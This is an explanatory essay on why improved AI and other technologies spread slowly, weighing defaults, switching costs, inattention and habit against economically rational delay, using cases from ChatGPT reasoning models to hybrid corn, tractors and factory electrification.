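# Why better AI often fails to change what people use: habits, defaults, switching costs and the speed of deployment

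## What it takes for a better product to change a habit

The spread of a technology, called its diffusion, often lags well behind improvements in the technology itself. ChatGPT's free users had access to a reasoning model, a stronger kind that works through a problem at length before answering, from January 2025, but fewer than 1% used one on a given day before August. In August the app began choosing between models automatically, and the share rose to 7% within days, according to figures from Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on his blog.

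### Existing, on offer, in use

Arguments about the speed of AI often confuse three dates: when someone first gets a system to do a task, when ordinary customers can first use a product that does it, and when people start using it, if they ever do. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, makes similar distinctions while arguing that AI will behave like earlier technologies. It defines invention as a new method, innovation as a product that applies the method, and adoption as the decision of one person or organisation to use it.

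Reasoning models reached free users much faster than those users adopted them. OpenAI previewed its small reasoning model o3-mini in December 2024 and opened it to free users on 31 January 2025. To use it, they had to select "Reason" when writing a message or ask for a new answer (OpenAI, 2025). Half a year later, hardly anyone on the free plan was using it on a typical day.

Rationing might explain part of this, but it's a poor explanation for more than 99% of free users not using the model at all. A daily limit would reduce how much each person used the model, whereas Altman counted how many people used it. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many questions a day free users could ask.

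People who announce a capability jump (a large, rapid improvement in what a technology can do) are usually referring to when the capability first exists. Anyone interested in jobs or productivity needs to know when people start using it. Capability overhang is the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them.

Breadth of adoption is the share of people who use a technology at all, while intensity of use is how much of their time or work runs through it. The two can differ widely even in a single survey. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column on a national survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, reports that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026 and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. But fewer than 3% of job tasks were done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them.

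The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports hours from the same survey. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2%. Dividing 6.3 by 39.2 suggests that a weekly user spent about 16% of working time using AI, assuming users work about as many hours as everyone else. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2024 gives about 14.5%. So most of the growth in AI-assisted hours came from more people using the tools, and only a little from each person using them more. These figures rely on people's own estimates of their time, so they aren't exact, but misremembering can't explain the gap between 39% and 6%.

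### Why people stay with what they have

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Chrome sends searches to Google, and Microsoft's Edge sends them to Bing, unless the user changes the setting. ChatGPT changed its default in August 2025. Users previously had to switch by hand between fast, reasoning and coding models, but GPT-5 was meant to pick the right approach for each question (9to5Mac, 2025).

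A switching cost is the money, time or effort a user spends, or the data they lose, when changing products. A new bank account may be free, but somebody still has to move every regular payment. Chatbots have switching costs too, now that they remember their users. Anthropic promotes its chatbot with a page called *Switch to Claude without starting over*, aimed at people who have "spent months teaching another AI how you work".

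Inattention means not considering the choice at all. A phone contract can renew for years at a bad price without its owner ever deciding to keep it. From outside, this looks just like a switching cost, but a large enough gain will overcome a switching cost and not inattention, because an inattentive person never sees the gain.

The distinction between inattention and switching costs matters in Medicare Part D, the US programme in which older people choose among about 50 private drug plans and stay in last year's plan if they take no action. Only a little over 10% of those with a default plan switch in a given year. In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019) first tried a model that attributed all of this inertia to switching costs. It implied an average switching cost of more than $1,000, in a market where the average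 premium was about $550 a year. When they allowed for some enrollees not looking at other plans, the estimate fell to roughly $660. Their fullest model put the average chance that an enrollee paid attention at 32%. Switching costs still stayed very large for the least careful choosers.

People paid attention mostly in response to bad news about their current drug plan. A $100 rise in its premium raised the chance of paying attention by 10.4 percentage points. Heiss and colleagues could not test whether good news about a rival plan has the same effect, because their model assumes that people learn about rivals only once they have started looking. That assumption is reasonable for drug plans, but perhaps less so for AI products that get news coverage.

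A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) begins with a professor who heads for the doorway he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for building work. When he notices, he takes another door, so habits can give way once something interrupts them. They can also survive a fall in quality. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes an experiment where people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema disliked a stale batch but ate as much of it as they did when it was fresh.

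Some psychologists reject this account. Kruglanski and Szumowska argued in 2020 that specific goals drive all human action, which would mean the professor still had a goal of using the old door. Wood and colleagues reply that no experiment could refute this claim, because one can always suggest another goal afterwards. They also cite bus riders with strong habits, who kept riding however they framed their intentions. If goals drive everything, a sufficiently better product should win over habitual users on its merits, whereas on the habit account something has to break their routine first.

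Inertia is the general term for staying with the current option because of defaults, switching costs, inattention or habit. Two other ideas explain why people may see little reason to switch even when they consider the alternatives.

An experience good is a product whose quality a user can judge only after trying it, like a restaurant. Chatbots seem to be experience goods, since people have to ask a reasoning model a hard question to learn what it adds. Equitable Growth's column reports that workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, while age, education and sex explain little. Learning by experience would produce this pattern, but keen people also start earlier, so it doesn't prove that experience is the cause.

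A complement is something else that must change before a technology delivers its benefits. For example, an induction hob is no use to a cook whose pans don't work on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites the economic historian Paul David on electric power. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the whole layout of the factory around production lines.

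### One user's decision

Most of this fits into a rule for a single user. The user switches only if he or she is paying attention and

perceived monthly gain × months the gain will last > switching cost.

Suppose a new product is worth $10 a month more than the old one, but a user who has never tried it guesses $2. The user expects the advantage to last six months, and switching costs $20 in time and bother. The perceived benefit is 2 × 6 = $12, which is less than $20, so the user stays with the old product. The true benefit is $60, so the user loses $40 by staying, because the guess was too low.

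The rule simplifies a model that Allcott, Castillo and colleagues built in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026) to explain why so few people leave Google. An attentive user in the model switches when the perceived gain per period, including personal taste, exceeds σ(1 − δ), where σ is the switching cost and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. Dividing both sides by 1 − δ gives the rule above, with 1/(1 − δ) in place of the number of months. If δ is 5/6, that number is six. They assume that people know the quality of the product they already use but may misjudge the other one until they have used it for a period. They also separate users who never pay attention from users who do so only now and then.

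Rapid progress in AI can make people slower to switch products, because a better product's lead may be unusually short. A user who expects a rival to catch up within three months won't switch even for a perceived gain of $6 a month, since the total of $18 is less than the $20 cost of switching.

Companies and regulators can try to change the outcome in several ways, each acting on a different part of the rule. The table applies them one at a time to the same user.

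| Remedy | What changes | Perceived benefit against cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to choose | The user pays attention | $12 against $20 | Stays |
| Free trial | Perceived gain rises from $2 to $5 a month | $30 against $20 | Switches |
| Data transfer | Switching cost falls from $20 to $5 | $12 against $5 | Switches |
| Better product, improvement unnoticed | True gain rises from $10 to $30 a month | $12 against $20 | Stays |
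| Better product, improvement partly noticed | Perceived gain rises from $2 to $6 a month | $36 against $20 | Switches |
| Changed default | The new product arrives unless the user acts | No decision needed | Uses the new product |

AI companies are already trying data transfer. Anthropic lets users bring their context from another chatbot with one copy-and-paste, and Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced a similar way to import memories and chat history into its Gemini app. The companies probably built these tools because they think switching costs hold back some of their rivals' customers. That isn't evidence that switching costs hold back most people, and a transfer tool doesn't help someone who never thinks about moving.

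Changing the default is the only remedy in the table that works on inattentive people without first getting their attention. It can also teach people about an experience good by getting them to use it, as Allcott and colleagues found when they paid Google users to try Bing. But it works just as well for a worse product. If the new default is worse for somebody by $3 a month, switching back would save them $18 over six months and cost $20, so they stay too. Usage after a change of default is therefore weak evidence of what people prefer.

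In the example of the unnoticed improvement, the true gain could rise to $100 a month and the user would still be comparing $12 with $20, because the rule doesn't include the true gain. A more capable product affects the user's decision only if it changes what the user perceives, through trying the product or hearing what other people report. Even experts can perceive much less improvement than there is. OpenAI's testers found 39% fewer major errors on difficult real-world questions in o3-mini's answers than in those of its predecessor, o1-mini, but preferred the newer model's answers only 56% of the time. Someone asking for a recipe would presumably notice even less, though the true gain for that person may also be close to zero, in which case staying with the current product is a sound decision.

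People who decide to switch to a new product don't always change their behaviour. Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016), in *Habit slips*, asked consumers about products they had bought and meant to use. In a quarter of the cases where buyers failed to use a product, they had slipped back into old habits. The researchers then gave people a new fabric refresher for four weeks. Those who tied it to an existing laundry habit used it 13.28 times on average, against 11.17 in the control group, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. People with strong laundry routines tended to fall back on them even when they liked the product and intended to use it.

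Someone who stays with an old product may never have looked at alternatives, may have looked but been put off by switching costs, or may have looked and concluded, perhaps rightly, that the old product is better. Usage data look the same in all three cases. Heiss and colleagues separated them in two ways. First, some enrollees, mostly newcomers to the programme, had no existing plan to keep and had to choose one, so their choices showed what people pick when they do look. Second, the model assumes that past events, such as a change in the old plan's premium, prompt people to look, while the costs and features of next year's plans determine what they then choose. Finding out which reason usually stops people from switching therefore calls for experiments or unusually detailed records like these.

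Forecasters of AI deployment also need to know why people stay with the products they already use. If most people stay because they misjudge the new product or never consider it, when a capability appears is a weak guide to when it will be widely used, and one company could move millions of people in a week by changing a default. If they stay because the gain is small for them, or because their workplaces haven't yet adapted to the technology, redesigning an app won't make them switch much sooner. The delay before wide use matters for AI safety because it could give researchers and regulators time to find what is wrong with a system, but low usage could also persuade them that there is no hurry.

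## The case that habit, defaults and switching costs hold people back

Economists worked out the theory of switching costs in the 1980s, and two 1987 papers by Paul Klemperer did much to shape it. In the standard models, customers know how good every product is and make no mistakes. They stay with a worse product because switching would cost them more than they would gain. Psychologists and behavioural economists make the stronger claim that people often stay even when switching would leave them better off.

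### How sellers profit from customers who stay

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the models that followed. The simplest has two firms, one customer and two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs either firm $10 per period, and switching firms costs the customer $4. In the second period, the firm that already has the customer can charge just under $14, because its rival can't go below $10 without losing money and the customer would pay another $4 to switch. Both firms expect this, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to $6, which is $4 below cost.

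The customer pays $6 and then $14, the same $20 that two periods would have cost without a switching cost. So being stuck with a seller doesn't always make a customer poorer. But the early discount often fails to make up for the later price. Firms may spend the profit they expect to make later on advertising instead of discounts, and a very low introductory price attracts people who leave when the offer ends. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits on balance, though they cite one study of orange juice and margarine that found the opposite.

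A seller can also exploit its existing customers by letting quality fall. If the firm in the example kept its second-period price at $10 and let its product become $3.90 worse than the rival's, a fully informed customer would still stay, solely because of the switching cost. The rival's best chance is to attract people who haven't chosen yet. Farrell and Klemperer note that switching costs make it hard to win over an established firm's customers but can make it easier to enter a market by serving newcomers, because a firm with many existing customers prefers to keep its price high and profit from them.

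Some estimates of switching costs are too large to take literally. One study put the average cost of changing breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data. Picking up a different box takes little effort, so the estimate probably also includes taste, habit and not looking at other brands, much as the $1,000 estimate for Medicare drug plans did.

### A preference for whatever is already there

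In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named the stronger claim status quo bias, a tendency to choose an option more often merely because it is the current one. They gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. In one, some students were told they had inherited money and chose among four investments. Others were told that the money was already in one of the four, and that the tax and fees for moving it were insignificant. Across the questions, students tended to favour an option when it was described as the existing one.

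Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from their results that, of two equally popular options, the one already in place would be chosen 59% of the time. With four equally popular options, the existing one would be chosen 38.5% of the time and the others 20.5% each. The bias was weaker when students had a strong preference and stronger when they had more options to compare. Later experimenters reproduced the effect in three of four scenarios, but not in a choice of car colour.

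The students had no money at stake, and nobody can say which investment was best for them. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore looked at the health plans of Harvard's own employees. In 1980, 62% of those enrolled had the traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan. Cheaper plans then gained ground, but mostly among new employees, since only about 3% of staff changed plan in a typical year. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional plan, compared with 22.7% of newer employees. Employees would have had to switch plans at about ten times the actual rate to bring the earlier enrollees' choices close to those of the newer employees.

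Like the Medicare study, this one infers what people want from the choices of newcomers. It's a good method, but long-standing employees had doctors they knew, and joining a rival plan could mean giving them up. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a cheaper version that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan within a year, about 5% of everyone enrolled. So at least some of the people who had stayed put were paying attention, and they would accept a change that saved them money and left their medical care as it was.

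Samuelson and Zeckhauser themselves warn that sticking with a choice is not evidence of bias. Fewer than 2.5% of members of the main US pension fund for teachers changed how they split their contributions in a given year. But new and long-standing members of the same age made similar choices, so most of the long-standing members may have had no reason to change.

They offer several explanations for the bias where it exists. Some are rational, such as the time it takes to analyse the options again. Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which lowers the perceived gain in the switching rule. Suppose a new plan is better than the old one by $30 in some respects and worse by $20 in others, so its true gain is $10. Someone who counts losses double sees $30 − $40 = −$10 and stays, even if switching is free.

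### A pension plan that changed its default

A 401(k) is an American pension plan into which employees pay part of their salary before tax. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health-care and insurance company that changed the default in its plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone, decide how much to save and choose among nine funds. After that, the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined, and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a low-risk investment that resembles a savings account. The funds on offer and the company's contributions stayed the same.

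Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, 86% of those hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired in the year before it. The company had also begun to let people join sooner, but Madrian and Shea found separately that this made almost no difference.

Joining was probably the better choice for most people who planned to stay, because after a year's service the company added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary. Employees' behaviour also suggests they wanted to be in the plan. Earlier hires were more likely to have joined the longer they had worked there, and people the company enrolled automatically hardly ever left after the first month. Madrian and Shea conclude that those who hadn't joined had mostly put off a complicated decision. In the switching rule, the effort of deciding is a switching cost, which people face today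 for a benefit that may be decades away.

Under the new rule, 61% of new employees saved exactly 3% of their pay in the money market fund, a combination that only 1% of earlier hires had. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of new employees would have joined the plan anyway and picked a different rate. Most earlier participants saved 6% or more. After the first year of service, the company contributes $600 a year for an employee who earns $40,000 and saves 3%, and $1,200 for one who saves 6%.

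Automatic enrolment raised total saving at first. Under the new rule, 86% of new employees took part and saved an average of 4.4% of their pay, or about 3.8% per new employee. Among those hired the year before, 37% took part and saved an average of 7.4%, or about 2.7% per employee. But before the change, 61% of all eligible employees, including those with long service, were in the plan, and earlier hires who took part saved 7.2% on average, or about 4.4% per employee. If new employees never moved off the default, the workforce would eventually save less than before. *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), a critical Econlib blog post, quotes Madrian and Shea's own warning that automatic enrolment might reduce total saving within a few years. The long-term effect depends largely on how quickly participants leave the default, and the share still at it fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months.

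The default also affected the choices of employees it didn't apply to. Those hired before automatic enrolment began had to choose a fund, but the ones who joined the plan after it began were much more likely to pick the money market fund. Since they chose actively, Madrian and Shea suggest that they took the default as advice from their employer. The journal version, *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), attributes the default's effect to both inertia and this apparent advice. A default can therefore make an option seem better as well as save people the trouble of choosing.

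### A health plan that cost more whatever happened

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel came close to ruling out one objection to these results, that people who stay have reasons researchers don't see. He studied the insurance choices and medical claims of about 8,000 employees of a large American firm, according to his summary for general readers, LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014).

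The firm replaced its health plans one year and made all employees choose a new one. In later years, anyone who did nothing kept the same plan, though prices changed a good deal. Several plans covered the same treatments from the same doctors and differed only in what employees paid. For some employees, the new prices made one of these plans dominated, meaning that another plan would have left them with more money however much medical care they needed. Most of them kept the dominated plan.

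This is better evidence than the other cases offer because it doesn't depend on guesses about employees' tastes, such as how much they valued a doctor or feared a large bill. New employees, who had no existing plan to keep, also chose differently from similar colleagues who did. Handel estimates from a model that the average employee would switch only if another plan were worth about $2,032 a year more than the current one.

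The $2,032 switching cost is probably too large to reflect only the trouble of filling in an enrolment form. Handel's model combines all inertia into one number, so it can't separate the trouble of switching from never having looked at the alternatives. It therefore leaves open whether a much larger saving would have led these employees to switch.

Some healthy employees stayed in more comprehensive plans than they needed. This was a mistake for them, but because they made few claims, it kept prices down for everyone in those plans. When Handel simulated a workforce with less inertia, people chose better for themselves, but healthy employees left the comprehensive plans and prices there rose, leaving employees as a group worse off.

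### Commuters and students who had to change

In February 2014 a two-day strike closed many London Underground stations and forced many commuters to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems, 2017) used travel-card records to compare commuters' journeys before and after the strike, with commuters whose usual journeys weren't disrupted as a comparison group. About 5% of the affected commuters kept using a new route after the strike.

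The new route was very likely better for that 5%, because they had tried both and chose the new one once the old one reopened. The other 95% may have gone back because their old routes were already the best ones, or out of habit.

The 5% seem to have stayed on a worse route because they underestimated what they would gain by switching. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so commuters there had probably misjudged the alternatives. Trying another route takes little time compared with what it can save. A commuter who loses 20 minutes on a bad route but then finds one that saves two minutes a day gets the time back in two weeks. Larcom, Rauch and Willems argue that the burden of searching is too small to explain what they found, and that people experiment too little. Allcott and colleagues found something similar when they paid people to try another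 search engine.

Habit can also stop people before they compare options. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt asked students transferring to a new university about their exercise, newspaper reading and television watching before and after the move. Old habits survived only when the setting stayed much the same, for instance when a student did the activity in a similar place. Otherwise the habits broke down, and in some cases students began to act on their intentions instead.

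The study supports the idea that habits depend on familiar surroundings. If that's right, a new product has a better chance with people who have just moved house, changed jobs or bought a new computer, because their old routine has already stopped. The study doesn't show that habit left anyone worse off, since none of the students was choosing between a better product and a worse one. Like inattention, a strong habit keeps people from applying the switching rule at all.

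### Whether QWERTY is a bad keyboard

The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the most famous example of an inferior product that survived. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he argued that small historical accidents had put it ahead. One was Frank McGurrin's win on a QWERTY machine in an 1888 typing contest in Cincinnati. McGurrin was an unusually good typist who had memorised the keys. Typing schools taught QWERTY because offices had it, and offices bought it because typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

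*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence that Dvorak was much better than QWERTY and found it poor. The Navy trial had serious flaws, and Dvorak himself was a naval officer and the Navy's leading expert in this kind of study. In a trial that Earle Strong ran for the US government in 1956, ten typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. Strong then gave them further training alongside a group who had stayed with QWERTY, and the QWERTY group improved more. His trial was too small to settle the matter, but Liebowitz and Margolis also cited ergonomic research that put Dvorak's advantage at only a few per cent.

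Whether staying with QWERTY was a mistake depends on which data are right. Take a typist who earns $50,000 a year, or about $25 an hour, and types for a fifth of the working day. A layout that is 5% faster is worth $500 a year. At Strong's pace, retraining takes at least 100 hours and so costs at least $2,500, which would take at least five years to recover. Many sensible people would decline to retrain on those terms, though declining would be foolish if the Navy's figure of ten days were right.

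This argument applies only to people who already type. Beginners have no old skill to lose, but nearly all of them learn QWERTY too. Farrell and Klemperer think a network effect explains this, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. A common keyboard layout, for example, lets people type on each other's machines. If Dvorak is 5% faster and typing takes up a fifth of working time, sharing the common layout must be worth at least 1% of earnings to beginners, or they would choose Dvorak.

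The network effect may be weak, since most people type on their own keyboard and anyone can reprogram a computer to use another layout. In that case, QWERTY's survival would suggest that Dvorak has no real advantage. Farrell and Klemperer doubt this because QWERTY and its minor variants dominate in many languages with different common letters, and have done so through large changes in technology. It would be remarkable if one layout were best in all those cases. But their calculation assumes that beginners compare the two layouts, and most have probably never considered Dvorak. Inattention would lead them to QWERTY even without a strong network effect.

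The exchange doesn't refute David's broader idea that early accidents can settle which standard everybody uses. But his example is much weaker than he thought, because nobody has shown that QWERTY is much worse than the alternatives. A modest improvement can still be hard to adopt. If everyone changed layout at once, trained typists would have to relearn, while future beginners would get much of the benefit. If the change were gradual, the first people to switch would be using a layout that few others use. Either way, it can be reasonable for each typist to stay with the old layout even if a change would be good for typists as a whole.

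### How big the gains were

The alternatives in these cases were modestly better than what people already had and did much the same job. The pension plan offered the same funds throughout, Handel's dominated plan covered the same doctors as the other plans, and the commuters still went to the same office. A better keyboard would have saved a few per cent of typing time. These cases don't show how people respond to a product that is several times better or can do something the old one can't.

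A large improvement in AI would weaken some causes of inertia more than others. It can outweigh a switching cost, and the status quo bias that Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured shrank when people had strong preferences. These two causes therefore become weaker reasons to expect inertia as products improve, but inattention may not.

In Farrell and Klemperer's account of home video, early disc players failed partly because they couldn't record television programmes, as video recorders could. Early DVD players couldn't record either, but by then many households already had a video recorder and were willing to own both machines. Using competing products at the same time, known as multihoming, let buyers get DVD's better quality without giving up recording. People who can try a new chatbot while keeping the old one are in a similar position, though they still have to think of trying it.

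Researchers also tend to study inertia where it is surprising. When a better product quickly replaces a worse one, they have no puzzle to explain, so famous cases can't show how often inertia outweighs quality. The decisions in these cases also differ from everyday software choices. Employees choose a pension or health plan once, or once a year, and may not find out for years whether they chose well. Somebody who asks a chatbot a question sees the answer at once and can choose again the next day, and so has many more chances to notice a better product, but also many more chances to form a habit.

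Even some very large improvements have spread slowly, as electric power did in factories, but the owners who waited to adopt it may have been right.

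## The case that slow adopters are waiting for good reasons

Most technologies spread slowly, including many that nearly everyone ended up using. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites a study of 265 innovations that typically took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Many economists blame frictions, which are obstacles such as ignorance or lack of credit that keep people from making a profitable change.

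The rival view is that switching was often not yet worthwhile. A late adopter may have judged correctly that the new product isn't better for their purposes, is too expensive, or is useless without something else that will take years to arrive. People who hold this view accept that some adopters make mistakes, but they object that researchers call a delay a mistake before working out what switching would have required.

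### Hybrid corn spread first where it paid most

Hybrid corn, grown from seed made by crossing inbred parent plants, yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the early 1930s. Farmers in Iowa started years before farmers in Alabama and switched faster once they had started, so the Alabama farmers seemed backward.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the figures for each state and district:

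share of corn land under hybrids = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the year, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, b sets how steeply it climbs, and a sets when the climb begins. In this model, regions can differ only in K, b and a, and Griliches looked for an economic reason for each difference.

Southern farmers began planting hybrid corn later largely because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area's growing season, pests and diseases. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn land under hybrids in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share after 1948. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches compared the year each area reached 10% with the year hybrids first clearly beat the older varieties in local trials. Ranking the areas by each date gave nearly the same order,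 with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be an exact match). Seed companies had followed profit too, and mostly entered the areas with the most corn first.

Farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where they stood to gain more from it. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels on good land. A 15% improvement adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50, and 3 on land that yields 20. A farmer with 40 acres of the good land gains 300 bushels a year, and one with 10 acres of the poor land gains 30. Differences in yield and in corn acreage per farm explained much of why some areas took about four years to go from 12% to 88% adoption and others took eight or more.

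By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt, the Midwest's main corn-growing region, was hybrid. In the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, the share had levelled off at 30 to 60%. Yields there were low and erratic, and hybrid seed didn't pay except on the better or irrigated land. Most of the farmers who hadn't switched had no reason ever to do so, so it would have been wrong to count them as slow.

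Even where hybrid corn paid well, farmers doubted it at first, and almost no one planted a whole farm with it in the first year. Griliches regards this as sensible. Corn yields vary with the weather, so the smaller a seed's advantage, the more seasons it takes to notice. Farmers could judge hybrid seed only by using it, but they could try it cheaply on a corner of a field.

Poor land and poor farmers usually went together, which weakens the argument. Slow adoption in the South might have reflected a lack of schooling or money as well as low profits, and Griliches concedes that he can't easily separate these. The western plains support his case, since adoption was slow there although the farmers weren't especially poor. Measures of living standards also failed to explain the differences between states. But his evidence is about regions. He accepts that personality, education and social position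 may determine which farmer in a district adopts first, so some of the last farmers in Iowa may have been wrong to wait.

Griliches also predicted that where farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, a closer look would show that the profit was smaller than it appeared. This prediction is a good reason to check each case. But if economists always assumed it was true, it would be as hard to refute as the claim that every habit serves a hidden goal, because they could always propose another cost.

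### Tractors, horses and wages

Economists found the slow adoption of farm tractors harder to explain. After inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. Sally Clarke estimated in 1991 that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri think that comparing tractor prices across the decades leaves out changes in tractor quality and in the cost of farming with horses. Using prices and specifications for almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955, they estimated that average quality more than doubled. The price of a tractor barely changed, so the price of a given amount of tractor work fell a good deal. Working with horses takes a lot of labour, so its cost depended heavily on farm wages, which were flat until about 1930, halved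 by 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

An invented example shows why wages matter so much. Suppose a job takes 100 hours of labour and $20 of other costs with horses, or 40 hours and $50 of other costs with a tractor. At 40 cents an hour, horses cost $60 and the tractor costs $66, so a careful farmer keeps the horses. At 60 cents an hour, horses cost $80 and the tractor costs $74, so the farmer should switch, although the tractor is no better or cheaper than before.

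Their model is an elaborate version of this comparison. Each year a farmer rents whatever mix of tractors, horses, workers and land makes the most profit. The price of renting a tractor for a year is

this year's price − next year's price of the same tractor ÷ (1 + interest rate)

plus fuel and repairs. Take a $1,000 tractor that loses a tenth of its value each year through wear, with interest at 5%. Using it for a year costs 1,000 − 900 ÷ 1.05, or about $143. If better manufacturing is also about to make new tractors 10% cheaper, the used one will fetch only $810, and the year costs about $229. Expected progress makes it more expensive to adopt now, so some people who wait for the next model are doing the sums correctly.

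Manuelli and Seshadri put the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 into their model, in which farmers face no frictions, and computed how many tractors farmers should have used. The result closely follows the real S-shaped curve, including the slow start. When they held wages at their 1910 level, the model gave about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall was much larger when they held tractor quality at its 1910 level instead.

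The fit is less impressive than it looks, because some of it is built in. The researchers chose the model's settings so that the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to farm output, matched the actual figures in 1910 and 1960, and they adjusted farm productivity every year to match actual output. They also used the history of tractor and horse use to estimate how readily farmers swap one for the other. Their estimate is high, with farmers using about 5.5% more tractor work relative to horse work when its relative cost falls by 1%. The model's figures for farm employment and land prices are a fairer test, because the model wasn't tuned to match them. Their correlations with the actual figures are 0.73 for employment and 0.67 for land prices.

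Some of the model's assumptions also remove frictions. It lets a small farmer rent a tenth of a tractor, which was only partly realistic, although some farmers did hire neighbours who owned one. It uses five-year average prices, which Manuelli and Seshadri say stand in for the cost of adjusting. After 1940, farmers in the model give up horses considerably faster than real farmers did. Real farmers may have kept their horses out of habit, or because it made sense to keep animals they already owned.

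The tractor study shows that slow adoption isn't proof of inertia, though it doesn't rule inertia out. A researcher who ignores wages and quality will conclude that farmers were foolish when they may not have been. Gross's *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* adds a reason why an average measure of quality can mislead. Early tractors could do only a few jobs, and they spread quickly for those jobs but hardly at all for others until manufacturers built more versatile machines. A farmer whose crop needed other work had no suitable tractor to adopt yet.

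### Factories that had to be rebuilt

New corn seed and tractors could replace what a working farm already used, but electric motors brought most of their benefit only after the owner had changed the factory around them.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, which turned all day even when few machines were in use. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how others then gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and how a few put a motor on every machine.

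Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The larger gain came from putting a motor on each machine, which let owners arrange machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports of 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

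Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the start was slow mostly because it wasn't profitable to replace factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $100, including $20 for a building and machines that the owner has already paid for. A new electric factory could make it for $85, including the building and machines. Anyone building from scratch should choose electric. The existing owner can't recover the $20 by switching, so he compares $85 with $80 and keeps the old factory until it wears out. Trained typists who stay with QWERTY are in a similar position, since they have already spent the time learning it.

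Electricity from the big regional utilities became much cheaper after 1914–17, and firms built many new plants in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so they probably shared a cause. David and Wright also credit changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. As with tractors, more expensive labour made the labour-saving method worth adopting.

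Some of the delay is harder to excuse. Crocker's reports were in print by 1901, yet engineers were still vigorously defending group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine turned its line shafts with electric motors until 1962. Owners who waited did have some reasons. Putting a motor on every machine required five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, and the glowing reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify, which may have had the most to gain. Still, a 20% rise in output would have paid for a lot of motors, and some owners had probably stopped considering whether to switch.

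### Why AT&T took until 1978 to finish

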